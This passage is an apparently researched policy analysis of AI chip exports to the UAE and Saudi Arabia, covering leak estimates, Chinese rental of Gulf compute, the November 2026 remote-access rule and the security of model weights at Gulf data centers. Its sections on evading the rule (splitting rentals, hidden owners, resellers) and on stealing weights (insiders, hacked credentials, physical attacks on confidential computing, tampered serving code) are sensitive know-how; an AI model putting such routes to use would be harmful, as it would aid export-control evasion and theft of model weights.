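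The argument that servers are too bulky to smuggle is strong for a working campus, particularly one with American staff in the building, but much less useful for false sales. Servers on their way to a customer are already packed and on a truck, and people move heavy freight around the world all the time. If the indictment in the Super Micro case is right, bulk did not stop smugglers from moving about 16,000 chips in three weeks.

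Some Nvidia chips are sold in units smaller than a big rack. The cases Faisal counted involved A100, H100, H200 and B200 chips, which manufacturers commonly sell in eight-chip servers. A few people with a forklift can handle one of these servers. The UAE's exemption covers advanced chips in any kind of server, so an approved buyer could choose the smaller ones.

Counting racks also requires knowing where they should be and being allowed in. BIS left the address column blank for G42 and Core42 in the list of approved recipients, so nothing in the list ties their chips to the Abu Dhabi campus. (How well inspections and location checks work is a question for later.)

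The exempt government agencies, which include the armed forces, would be even harder to check. An American inspector can probably get into a hall that OpenAI uses, but may not be allowed into the computer room of an Emirati intelligence service or air base. A ministry's data center would also usually have no American tenant to notice a missing server.

There's no public sign that any agency plans to buy chips on a large scale. An order for thousands would itself be a warning, if the supplier reported it. Sacks's argument is therefore strongest for the giant sites that attract the most attention, and weakest for small ones that few people outside the UAE have heard of.

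### How much would a leak matter?

If the UAE imported 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, as in the preliminary deal of 2025, and 1 percent of them went to China, the leak would be 5,000 chips a year, or about 70 racks. Based on Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B200, which belongs to the same generation as the GB300, is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. At that ratio, the leak would equal about 12,500 H100s a year, less than 3 percent of what smugglers probably took to China in 2025.

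A diversion from a Gulf campus would also look small next to legal sales. Until January 2026, BIS's default was to refuse licenses to sell China chips like the H200, an older Nvidia model with about as much processing power as the H100 but more memory. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review for some chips. A chip qualifies for this review if its total processing performance, the US rules' measure of computing power, is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below a set limit. An exporter may ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers in the United States.

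The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) that the new policy could allow exports of up to one million chips. CNAS put the figure at 900,000, according to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*. Both are estimates of what BIS could approve under the rule, so actual deliveries may be much lower.

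| Quantity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 1 percent of 500,000 GB300s | about 12,500 a year |
| 10 percent of 500,000 GB300s | about 125,000 a year |
| Megaspeed's unaccounted-for chips | about 111,000 |
| All chips smuggled to China in 2024 | about 159,000 (range 64,000 to 419,000) |
| All chips smuggled to China in 2025 | about 480,000 (range 189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| H200s that BIS could license for China | up to about 1 million |

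The comparison slightly understates the case for worrying about the Gulf. China can't legally buy GB300s, and a company training a large model would rather have 70 of the newest racks than the same computing power in older chips. Even a few racks might matter if the buyer were the Chinese military.

Licensed sales also carry conditions that smugglers avoid. The seller of an H200 has to name any remote users in China and several other countries, and an independent American laboratory has to test the chips before export. The policy also doesn't let Gulf companies pass H200s on. BIS still presumes it should refuse licenses for shipments to China from third countries and for sales to Chinese companies' sites outside China.

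A leak of 10 percent would be far more serious. At 125,000 H100-equivalents a year, it would be slightly larger than the gap in Megaspeed's inventory and equal to about a quarter of all smuggling in 2025. It would also involve moving nearly 700 racks a year, so the owners of the campus, and probably the Emirati state, would have to be complicit. But owners willing to do that could much more easily leave the racks where they are and rent them to Chinese customers.

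## Could Chinese companies use the chips without moving them?

Chinese companies can rent AI chips in foreign data centers and use them over the internet, and until November 2026 US export controls did little to stop them. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models this way in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies have also looked for chips to rent in the Middle East, but no public source seems to name a model they trained on American chips in a Gulf data center. Since November 19, 2026, a rule has required a US license to supply a Chinese company with more computing power than about 760 H100s provide, wherever the data center is. The rule seems to apply to G42, but a Chinese customer could get around it by hiding its ownership, renting through another company or staying just under the limit.

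### How a company rents compute

A customer who needs a few chips opens an account with a cloud company, picks a type of server and pays by the hour. A company that wants to train a large model usually rents hundreds or thousands of chips on a contract lasting months. Its engineers log in from their own offices, copy their data and software to the machines and start the run. When the run ends, they download the model's weights, which often fit on a single hard drive, and delete everything else.

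Chinese firms use two arrangements in Southeast Asian data centers, according to Asia Times. They buy computing power from the operator, or they install their own server cabinets in the operator's building. Either way, they train models abroad and then use them in China. US law already required suppliers to get a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, so a ByteDance office in Malaysia could not freely buy its own chips, but it could rent as many as it liked.

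Unlike smuggling, renting was legal, so nobody risked prison. The operator also handles the power, cooling and repairs. For a short project, renting is much cheaper. If each chip cost $3 an hour, renting a thousand for 90 days would cost about $6.5 million. Buying a thousand would cost about $34 million at the average price of Megaspeed's imports, and up to twice that from a smuggler, although the buyer could then use them for years.

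A renter can also use better chips than China can legally buy, such as Nvidia's GB300, which is too powerful for the case-by-case review that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now gives some sales to China. Renting in Malaysia also lets a company use Nvidia chips without importing them, which Beijing has discouraged. When the Trump administration said it would approve H200 sales, Chinese authorities asked big technology companies to consider domestic chips first, Asia Times reports.

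Renting has drawbacks. A foreign operator can close the account, perhaps in the middle of a training run, and might see what the customer is doing. China also bars companies from taking private data abroad, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times story reprinted in The Irish Times. So a company might train a general model overseas and then adapt it in China using a bank's records. The Chinese military would have even stronger reasons to keep its work off machines in Abu Dhabi, but a civilian company could train a model there and hand it over.

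### What Chinese companies have done abroad

The best evidence is from Southeast Asia. In November 2025 The Irish Times reported that Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, were training their latest language models in data centers there. Many of those data centers had high-end Nvidia chips similar to those American technology companies use.

In the most extensive publicly known case, ByteDance arranged a $2.5 billion chip deal in Malaysia through a foreign cloud partner, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*. Even at $100,000 per chip, including servers and networking, that would buy 25,000 chips.

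The evidence for the Gulf is much thinner. The Financial Times story also mentioned that Chinese companies were expanding their access to data centers in the Middle East. A Wall Street Journal headline, copied in Ben's Bites' *Sources*, said that Chinese AI companies were seeking to rent computing power in Southeast Asia and the Middle East to use Rubin, the Nvidia generation after the GB300. These reports are evidence of demand, but they don't identify a Gulf operator that agreed to rent, and "the Middle East" includes countries other than the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

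Some Chinese companies have a local presence that would make renting easier. The Carnegie Endowment reports that SenseTime announced a regional research headquarters in the UAE, and that Alibaba has an established business in Saudi Arabia and agreements to store cloud data in Oman. A research office needs computing power, but Carnegie does not report that either company used restricted American chips in the region, and storing data doesn't require them.

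The most specific lead on a Chinese company using the chips in the Gulf is humain-m3, an Arabic model that MiniMax trained for Humain, possibly on Humain's American chips. Neither company seems to have disclosed where the training took place.

The lack of a documented Gulf case isn't very reassuring, because renting leaves few public traces. Smuggled servers have to be shipped, stored and taken through customs, while a cloud contract is private. The FT story on Southeast Asia depended on people talking to reporters. Such rentals may also be rare in the Gulf, because most of its capacity is unfinished and suppliers to the region have needed US licenses since 2023. Operators therefore had fewer chips to rent out and more reason to be careful about customers.

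### Why US rules allowed it

US export controls cover the movement of items, and logging in to a server doesn't move any. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that letting a foreigner use a program on an American server was not an export as long as the foreigner couldn't download it.

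That made sense when cloud computing mostly meant email and office software, and nobody was rationing chips. After the US restricted chip sales to China in 2022, it meant that a Chinese company could not buy a chip in Singapore but could rent ten thousand. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data center company GDS, told Asia Times that US controls had limited reach because they restricted chip shipments but not the movement of data or trained models.

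The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its powers, does not explicitly address remote access, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the US Congress, would let BIS control remote access as well as exports and transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

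The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate, which referred it to the banking committee, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill doesn't seem to have advanced since. In June 2026 two House members introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. One of the sponsors complained of adversaries "renting what they can't buy", according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting would help honest companies that want legal protection when they report a customer, but it would do little about an operator that wanted to keep the customer's business.

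### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS announced a rule on remote access in mid-November without waiting for Congress. In its press release (BIS, 2026), it credited the National Security Council and the Treasury Department with both ordering and drafting the rule, which is unusual. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS is still responsible for issuing the licenses and catching violators.

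The rule uses an end-use control, which requires a license for a chip based on how it will be used. It does not treat logging in as an export. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center, "wherever located", if it knows that the data center will give a company from certain countries access to a significant volume of computing power. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its 2009 position considerably without fully abandoning it.

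Each part of that test matters for the Gulf:

- **The chips.** The rule covers AI chips and the servers that hold them, along with related software and technology. It doesn't matter how small a part the American chip is of a foreign-made machine, Morrison Foerster explains, so a server maker in Taiwan can't avoid the rule by building the chip into its own product.
- **The customer.** The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China is the important one here, and Hong Kong counts as part of it. The access can be direct or indirect.
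- **The amount.** A volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips involved. BIS counts chips at a single data center or at "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
- **The date.** The test applies when the chips ship and again if their use changes. If a data center fills up with local customers and takes on a Chinese developer two years later, its owner or operator needs a license at that point, even if it had no part in the original export.

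BIS will review applications case by case, so it can approve them. Oddly, this makes the policy stricter on buying chips than on renting them. BIS would start from a presumption of refusal if ByteDance wanted to buy GB300s for its own site in Abu Dhabi, but not if it wanted to rent the same chips in somebody else's building.

Operators that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those without one by then must stop or "face future export restrictions". BIS would therefore punish an operator that refused to stop mainly by cutting off its next shipment of chips. That threat is serious for a company with a half-empty campus but much weaker for one that already has all the chips it needs.

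The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees. BIS reasoned that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption depends on what the customer runs, so a company like ByteDance can do both exempt and controlled work on the same type of chip. TechRepublic linked ByteDance's rising spending on chips to TikTok, its cloud business and its language models. An operator would need no license to let ByteDance use 5,000 chips to recommend videos, but would need one if ByteDance's engineers used half of them at night to train a language model.

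Governments that tolerate evasion could also be punished. BIS threatened their countries with import restrictions and a lower status under US rules, and threatened to put the foreign companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Before acting against the UAE, the US would have to decide that its government had tolerated evasion rather than missed it, and then be willing to punish a close military partner.

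### How much compute is 12 million TPP?

TPP is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A total TPP of 12,000,000 is therefore equal to about 760 H100s.

Training runs rarely use a chip's full speed, and 40 percent is a reasonable assumption. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so 760 H100s would perform:

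760 × (9.9×10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8×10^6) ≈ 2.3×10^24 operations

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. The GB300 is much faster on 4-bit numbers, and US rules use whichever number size gives the highest TPP, so its TPP is about 60,000. The limit is therefore 200 chips, which is just under three of Nvidia's large racks and about 0.6 percent of the 35,000 chips that the US approved for G42 in November 2025. In 90 days, those 200 chips would do about 1.6×10^24 operations on 16-bit numbers. That is somewhat less than the H100s would do, because the GB300's TPP is based on its 4-bit speed, which much training doesn't use.

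A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. The table uses this rule to compare the limit with some real and hypothetical training runs. The figure for humain-m3 is calculated as if the model used all 428 billion parameters for each of a trillion tokens. Large models often use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the real figure is probably several times lower. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens.

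| Training run | Operations | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| humain-m3's Arabic training, high estimate | about 2.6×10^24 | about 100 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | about 3.3×10^24 | about 4 months |
| A run of 10^25 | 10^25 | about 13 months |
| A run of 10^26 | 10^26 | more than 10 years |

The largest training runs in 2026 probably use around 10^26 operations or more, though many leading models use less. A Chinese company that stayed under the limit at one site could not complete one of the largest runs in any useful time. But it could train something on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 in a few months, and as methods improve, the same compute produces a stronger model each year. It could also test ideas on small models before training a large one elsewhere.

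The rule limits how many chips a company can use at once, but not for how long. A company that rented 750 H100s for a year would get about 9×10^24 operations without triggering the rule.

### Does the rule bind G42?

BIS's new control, section 744.24, appears to apply to G42 despite the company's July approval, because that approval does not override part 744 of the regulations. An American supplier that knows G42 will rent a large cluster to Alibaba therefore needs a license to ship the chips, even though it doesn't need one for G42's other customers.

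The clause on changes of use may matter more, because G42 will probably find many of its customers after the chips arrive. If G42 signed up Alibaba next year, G42 itself would have to apply. Humain has the same duty, and so do Microsoft and Amazon when they run data halls in the Gulf. Splitting the Abu Dhabi campus into several sites, as Reuters' sources expect, wouldn't raise the limit if G42 runs them as a single system.

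It is not publicly known whether G42 has any large Chinese customers. If it does, it would have to seek a license by February 17, seven weeks before its own exemption expires. Asking Washington for permission to serve Chinese AI developers would be awkward while G42 is also asking to be treated as a trusted company, so it has a strong reason to turn such customers away or keep quiet about them.

The rule covers access by a Chinese company, whoever benefits from the work, so it could apply to MiniMax's work with Humain even though the customer was Saudi. If MiniMax trained the next version on more than 200 of Humain's GB300s, Humain would probably need a license. It would not need one for 190 GB300s, which could repeat the Arabic training in about five months even by the high estimate in the table.

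### Ways around the rule

The simplest way is to keep each rental below the limit. A Chinese company could rent just under the limit from each of ten unconnected operators and use about 7,500 H100s in total. It would struggle to train one large model across all of them, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange data. But much of a developer's work divides easily into separate jobs, such as running experiments, generating training data and serving finished models. The law firm Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is sensible legal advice, but an operator might also use such separation to keep its sites from counting as linked.

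It is also unclear whether several Chinese customers share one limit. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in others. If each customer had its own limit, a single data center could serve twenty Chinese startups with about 200 GB300s each without a license.

**Hidden owners.** BIS expects data centers and exporters to check customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. The check is easy for a company called ByteDance (Middle East), but much harder for a Dubai company with a local director, an owner in the British Virgin Islands and a private agreement with somebody in Shenzhen. A Chinese founder could also move a company's headquarters to Singapore so that it no longer had a Chinese parent on paper.

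BIS has left a related gap open. In September 2025 it issued a rule to extend Entity List restrictions to companies owned by listed companies, but it soon suspended the rule. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through January 10, 2027. The chip rules still cover a subsidiary with a Chinese parent. But an unlisted subsidiary of Singapore-based Megaspeed would not automatically face the restrictions that BIS put on Megaspeed in November, so a Gulf operator could take the subsidiary on as a customer without breaking the Entity List rules.

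A lawful customer can resell its computing time. Suppose G42 rents 2,000 chips to a software company in Kazakhstan, which sells most of the time to a reseller in Singapore, which sells it to a developer in Beijing. The rule covers this because it includes indirect access. But G42 has a contract only with the Kazakh company, and the others have good reason to hide the resale from it. Companies often resell cloud services for legitimate reasons, so G42 couldn't treat every reseller as a suspect.

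The rule applies only if the supplier or operator has "knowledge" of the Chinese use, which includes ignoring obvious signs of it. An operator that asks the required questions but receives convincing forgeries has probably not broken the rule. The Remote Access Security Act would cover more cases because its definition includes access on a reckless or negligent basis, but it would not make criminal convictions easier.

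These gaps are more useful to small customers than to large ones. A startup that wants 150 chips can stay below the limit. A company that wants 20,000 chips for a year has to rent them from a large operator, pay hundreds of millions of dollars and keep engineers logged in the whole time. Somebody at G42 or Humain would very likely work out who the customer was, and would then have to report it or take part in the deception. So as long as the operators are honest, the rule should do most to stop the largest rentals, which are also the most dangerous.

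A rule about foreign data centers may also push some demand back to smugglers. A Chinese company that loses its cluster in Malaysia still needs the computing power, and the rule would not apply to chips inside China.

### What industry objects to

The Commerce Department issued the 132-page rule without prior notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), so companies had little chance to object in advance. The rule is already in force, but the department is taking comments until January 19, 2027. So far the clearest criticisms come from law firms, whose clients would have to comply.

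Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider challenging the limit and the method of adding up chips. An operator might reasonably complain that 200 GB300s is a small cluster by today's standards, so a Chinese carmaker or drug company with no link to the military could exceed it. BIS would probably answer that it can license such customers. But an application takes time, and the customer may prefer a rival that rents out Chinese chips without seeking a license.

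The firm also says that BIS made "contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centers that served Chinese companies before the rule. Operators had good reason to think they could serve those companies, since BIS had told the industry so in 2009 and 2014. If BIS now treats some contracts from before the rule as suspect, companies that followed its advice could face penalties.

Morrison Foerster says it is unclear how the 90-day deadline fits with the exemption for recommender systems. An operator with ByteDance as a customer has to decide by February whether the exemption covers the whole contract, and it may have only ByteDance's own account of how the chips are used. "Future export restrictions" could range from extra paperwork to a complete ban on new chips. A cautious company would probably drop the customer, and the rule's drafters may have intended that.

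## Could model weights or technical know-how reach China?

Somebody could steal an AI model's weights from a Gulf data center without moving a chip, and the owner might never notice. No such theft at a Gulf site seems to have been publicly reported. But Microsoft already runs models from OpenAI and Anthropic on its chips in the UAE, and OpenAI will need many more copies there when Stargate UAE opens. The US no longer has an export control written for model weights. It created one in January 2025, never enforced it and removed it in November 2026. Know-how will probably spread more slowly, through people changing jobs, and China has less to gain from it.

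### What a thief would take

A model produces each word of an answer by multiplying its weights by numbers that represent the text so far, so the chips need the weights in memory while they run the model. A company can store its customers' files in one country and run the model in another, but it needs a full copy of the weights wherever the model runs. A busy data center keeps many copies loaded at once.

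Most leading developers don't publish the size of their models. If a model had a trillion weights and each took up one byte, the whole thing would be one terabyte, which fits on a drive that fits in a pocket. Sending it over a one-gigabit internet connection would take a little over two hours. Training such a model might take 10^26 operations. On H100s rented at $3 an hour and running at 40 percent of their top speed, that comes to:

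10^26 ÷ (9.9×10^14 × 0.4) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 70 million chip-hours, or about $210 million

The developer will also have paid for data, salaries and failed experiments. The thief benefits from all that spending without removing any files.

Someone who steals a model's weights can also alter the model in ways a paying customer can't. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that these safeguards are easier to remove for someone who has the weights.

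Chip controls would limit what China could do with a stolen model, but only partly. Serving it to millions of people would take many thousands of chips. But a single smuggled server with eight of Nvidia's B200s has enough memory to hold a trillion-weight model, and that might be all an intelligence agency needs. (A Chinese company can also imitate a model by training its own on the answers, which requires no access to a campus.)

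### Which models are in the Gulf

In November 2025 Microsoft said it was using its chips in the UAE to provide models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, as well as its own. It had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s (an older Nvidia chip) there and had US permission to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more.

Some of these models almost certainly run inside the country. When Ramakrishnan (2025) asked about this on Microsoft's support forum, an anonymous reply said that if a customer reserves capacity for OpenAI models in the UAE North region, the model is designed to run in that data center. A forum reply is weak evidence, but it fits what Microsoft has promised other customers. Microsoft also planned to process data for Copilot, its AI assistant, in the UAE, according to The National's *Microsoft brings AI data processing to UAE to boost compliance* (2025). An Emirati government expert told the newspaper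 that this would give the country control over "inference pipelines", the systems that run the models. She probably meant legal control over Emirati data, but the phrase might worry an American security officer.

OpenAI's own presence is smaller so far. It lets Emirati customers store their data in Microsoft's local data centers and may later serve them from its own infrastructure, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI offers UAE data residency for enterprise customers*. Storing chats doesn't require a local copy of the model, but running the model at Stargate UAE will. Epoch AI expects the site's first 200 megawatts to have the computing power of about 253,000 H100s, which is enough to run a great many copies.

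| Site | Models likely to be there | Who runs the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's cloud (UAE) | OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Microsoft's, already in use | Microsoft |
| Stargate UAE | OpenAI's, once the site opens | OpenAI and Oracle |
| AWS "AI Zone" (Saudi Arabia) | Humain's, and probably others that AWS sells | AWS |
| xAI site (Saudi Arabia) | xAI's Grok, perhaps including unreleased versions | Undisclosed |
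| Humain's own cloud (Saudi Arabia) | Probably Humain's own, such as its Arabic models | Humain |

The xAI site may become the most attractive target, because a site used for training can hold a model's weights months before the public knows the model exists. Abu Dhabi's media office has described Stargate UAE mainly as a place for running models, according to Gulf News' *Stargate UAE*, though nothing stops OpenAI from training there too.

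### What OpenAI and Microsoft have promised

OpenAI's undated statement on protecting its models at foreign sites, *OpenAI for Countries*, promises "hardware-backed security" and protection against insiders, advanced hackers and tampering with supplies. It also promises that nobody will get access to the company's models or information systems "without our direct approval".

OpenAI can enforce that promise for people who log in to its machines. It is less clear how the promise applies to a technician from Khazna, G42's data center subsidiary, who has no account on OpenAI's systems but can touch a running server while repairing a cooling pipe a few inches away. OpenAI hasn't said who will escort such technicians or who will employ the guards.

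OpenAI's promise to assess the risks before putting each new model at a site may be the most useful part of the statement, because the company acknowledges that some advanced models may be too dangerous for certain locations. It could therefore keep its best models in the United States and serve older ones from Abu Dhabi. But customers there will want the newest models, and OpenAI has good reason to please them. It has signed agreements with the emirate's government, sovereign investors and energy companies, and funds in the region are discussing joining a financing round of $20–30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

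In May 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that a second phase of the company's deal with G42 could include exporting model weights, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024). A senior Republican congressman warned that the deal could harm national security. Smith said Microsoft had not decided how to protect the weights and was considering a "vault within a vault", according to Gulf Business' *Microsoft, G42 deal could transfer US AI tech abroad*. Chavez describes this as physically and electronically isolating the chips and weights from the rest of the building. Microsoft doesn't seem to have confirmed publicly that it built one.

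Microsoft's agreement with G42 covers cybersecurity, physical security and technology transfer, and a joint committee is supposed to meet every quarter to check compliance. But Chavez thinks the agreement applies only to the cloud Microsoft runs itself. As of October 2025, he had found no equivalent agreement for Stargate UAE or the Saudi projects. If the parties have signed one since, they don't seem to have published it.

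### Who could take them

The most obvious insider is an employee of the American company. A few engineers must be able to load new models onto the machines, and anyone who can do that might be able to copy one. Local staff and contractors usually have less access to the software but more access to the building. China could bribe or threaten people in either group, or get its own recruit hired.

Outside hackers could get into the Abu Dhabi site without travelling to the Gulf. They could break into the developer's office network in California, steal an administrator's password and use it to log in to the site remotely.

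The Emirati or Saudi government could get model weights by ordering local staff to open a door, keep quiet about a visitor or hand over a machine. An American company could do little in the moment except shut its systems down. The UAE might want the weights for itself, so that it could keep using a model if Washington cut off its access. China would then get a copy only if the Emiratis shared theirs or failed to guard it.

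A theft like that would put the UAE's own investments at risk. Funds that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees own part of OpenAI, whose value depends on rivals not having its models. If OpenAI found out, it would presumably stop sending new models, and the stolen one would soon be out of date. But OpenAI might hesitate to accuse a government that hosts its machines and helps to finance it.

RAND, an American research institute, proposed a scale for this kind of threat in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It has five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a developer can probably keep out:

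1. Amateurs
2. Professional hackers who attack easy targets
3. Criminal groups and insiders
4. The ordinary operations of the most capable states
5. Those states' highest-priority operations

RAND's researchers described 38 ways to attack a developer, from stealing passwords to bribing staff. They thought no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

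In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections for its most capable models. It said they should stop most criminal groups but that it had not designed them to stop sophisticated state attackers. This puts the protections at about level 3, while a serious Chinese intelligence operation would be at level 4 or 5. Anthropic, whose models Microsoft serves in the UAE, therefore did not expect in 2025 to keep such an operation out anywhere, including in the US.

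### What encryption can and can't stop

A developer can encrypt the weights stored on a drive, which is called encryption at rest. A thief who takes the drive can't use the weights without the key. This works well against a dishonest repairman or a drive lost in the mail. But the chips can't compute with encrypted weights, so the server has to decrypt them before it can run the model, and someone who controls the running server can copy them then.

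Smith told Reuters in 2024 that nobody could yet encrypt weights during use and that promising methods were at least a year away. The main method is confidential computing, in which the processor sets up a sealed area that even the machine's administrator can't read and encrypts any data that leaves it. The developer's system sends the key to the weights only after verifying that the hardware is genuine and is running exactly the software the developer approved. If everything works, G42 couldn't read the model even if it owned the chips, the servers and the building.

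Nvidia's recent AI chips support confidential computing, so Smith's timetable was about right. OpenAI may mean the same thing by "hardware-backed security", but it hasn't said whether it will use confidential computing throughout Stargate UAE.

Confidential computing has weaknesses that someone with physical access to a server can exploit, which matters when somebody else owns the building. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail, which requires opening the server and putting a device costing less than $1,000 between its processor and memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors and showed that a thief could use such keys to fake the proof that Nvidia's protection relies on. Each GB300 is paired with a processor designed by Nvidia, so the attack may not work on the machines planned for Abu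 Dhabi. Still, an owner with years of private access to the hardware could try many other attacks.

It also can't stop approved software from misbehaving. If a hacker got into OpenAI's network and added a few lines of code to the program that serves the model, the hardware would still confirm that it was running the approved program and release the key.

A limit on outgoing data is a simpler defense. A thousand-word answer takes up about 6,000 bytes, so copying out a one-terabyte model would create as much traffic as about 170 million such answers. A cap can stretch a theft over the network from two hours to weeks, which gives security staff time to notice, but it does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

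### Does the Gulf add risk?

Chinese hackers have already broken into American companies with good security. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and read the messages of senior US officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. If such hackers can steal model weights through a developer's own network, moving some of the servers to Abu Dhabi adds little risk.

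In its 2025 rule, BIS argued that putting an advanced model in another country increases the risk of theft, even when the country is an ally and the recipient is trustworthy. That is surely right to some extent, because another site means more people with access and another building to guard. A thief needs only one copy and will look for the least secure site that has one. If the UAE's data centers are as well guarded as those in Texas, the added risk is small.

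The Gulf differs from Texas mainly in who can get to the machines and who can investigate a suspected leak. In Texas, the FBI can interview a suspicious technician and search his house, and the state's governor can't order a data center to let visitors in. In Abu Dhabi, American investigators would need help from a government whose national security adviser controls G42. Chinese companies also have a large legal presence in the UAE, which makes it easier for the Chinese government to meet and recruit people there.

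Hosting models in the Gulf therefore adds little to the risk of a purely digital attack, more to the risk of theft by local insiders, and most to the risk from anything the host government does or allows. Developers could avoid much of this added risk by serving only models whose theft they could tolerate, which in practice would mean models some months behind their best, but they have not promised to do so.

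### The export control that nobody enforced

The Biden administration tried to regulate this with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Besides limiting chips, the rule required a license to send abroad the weights of any closed model (one whose developer has not published the weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS would normally deny the license, because it reasoned that weights would be very hard to contain if they leaked even once.

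The control also covered some models that foreign companies trained on American chips. If G42 had trained a large enough closed model in Abu Dhabi, it would have needed a license to send the weights to another country. BIS exempted models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved.

Even if BIS had enforced the rule, it would not have kept American models out of the Gulf. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries could store their weights without a license almost anywhere outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, as long as they met BIS's security conditions. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, only these companies could store the weights outside the closest allies, and only in data centers that met strict standards. OpenAI could have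 put a model in Stargate UAE but would have needed a license to give G42 a copy.

Some of the AI Diffusion Rule's security conditions for weights were not due to apply until January 2026. Well before then, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told his enforcement officials to ignore the whole rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. When BIS repealed the rule in November 2026, it also deleted ECCN 4E091, the control list entry for weights, as Morrison Foerster explains.

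Removing it therefore had no immediate effect, but eliminated two protections that might have come into force. One was a legal minimum for security at foreign sites, where security now depends on licenses, contracts and the developer's judgment. The other was a requirement to ask permission before giving weights to a Gulf company. That was probably the more valuable protection, since OpenAI or Microsoft would have no control over a copy on G42's own machines.

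There was also a reasonable case against the control. It used training compute to measure how dangerous a model is. Many leading models of 2026 took fewer operations to train than the threshold of 10^26, so the control would have missed them. BIS could have lowered the threshold or based it on what models can do.

Some restrictions remain. The Entity List and the controls on weapons programs still apply to unpublished American technology, so a company that knowingly sent its weights to Huawei would probably need a license. Stealing weights is a crime under US law. The November control on remote access covers only computing power, so it doesn't protect weights. BIS can still write rules about weights into a chip license, as it may have done for Microsoft, whose 2025 approvals came with "updated and stringent technology safeguards". But since July 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and G42 haven't needed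 a license to bring chips into the UAE, so BIS can't set new conditions for them that way there, though it still can in Saudi Arabia.

### Know-how

In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a single bad cable can slow a training run that costs millions of dollars a week. Engineers learn to handle such problems mostly on the job.

The best-documented leak of such know-how to China happened in California. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about how the company's AI data centers work while secretly involved with technology companies in China. A jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026. No similar case from the Gulf seems to be public.

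OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE, so G42's staff will mainly learn about power, cooling and construction there. Humain's engineers will learn far more because they will run their company's own data centers. That experience will also make them more attractive hires for a Chinese cloud company in Riyadh.

Microsoft is teaching more than operations. It says it had almost 1,000 employees and related staff of 40 nationalities in the UAE in late 2025, including nearly 100 engineers. It had opened an engineering center in Abu Dhabi and a research lab whose staff specialize in large models and in post-training, the work that turns a raw model into a useful product. The lab's projects include training language models for African countries with outside researchers. That work is hard to object to, but the same skills would be useful to AI developers in China.

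Joint research is another route. In February 2025, Microsoft and G42 set up a foundation for responsible AI with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, whose Chinese partnerships had worried Gallagher's committee. Research on safety and ethics is mostly meant for publication, but a joint project on training methods would be more sensitive, especially if it gave visiting researchers accounts on a large cluster.

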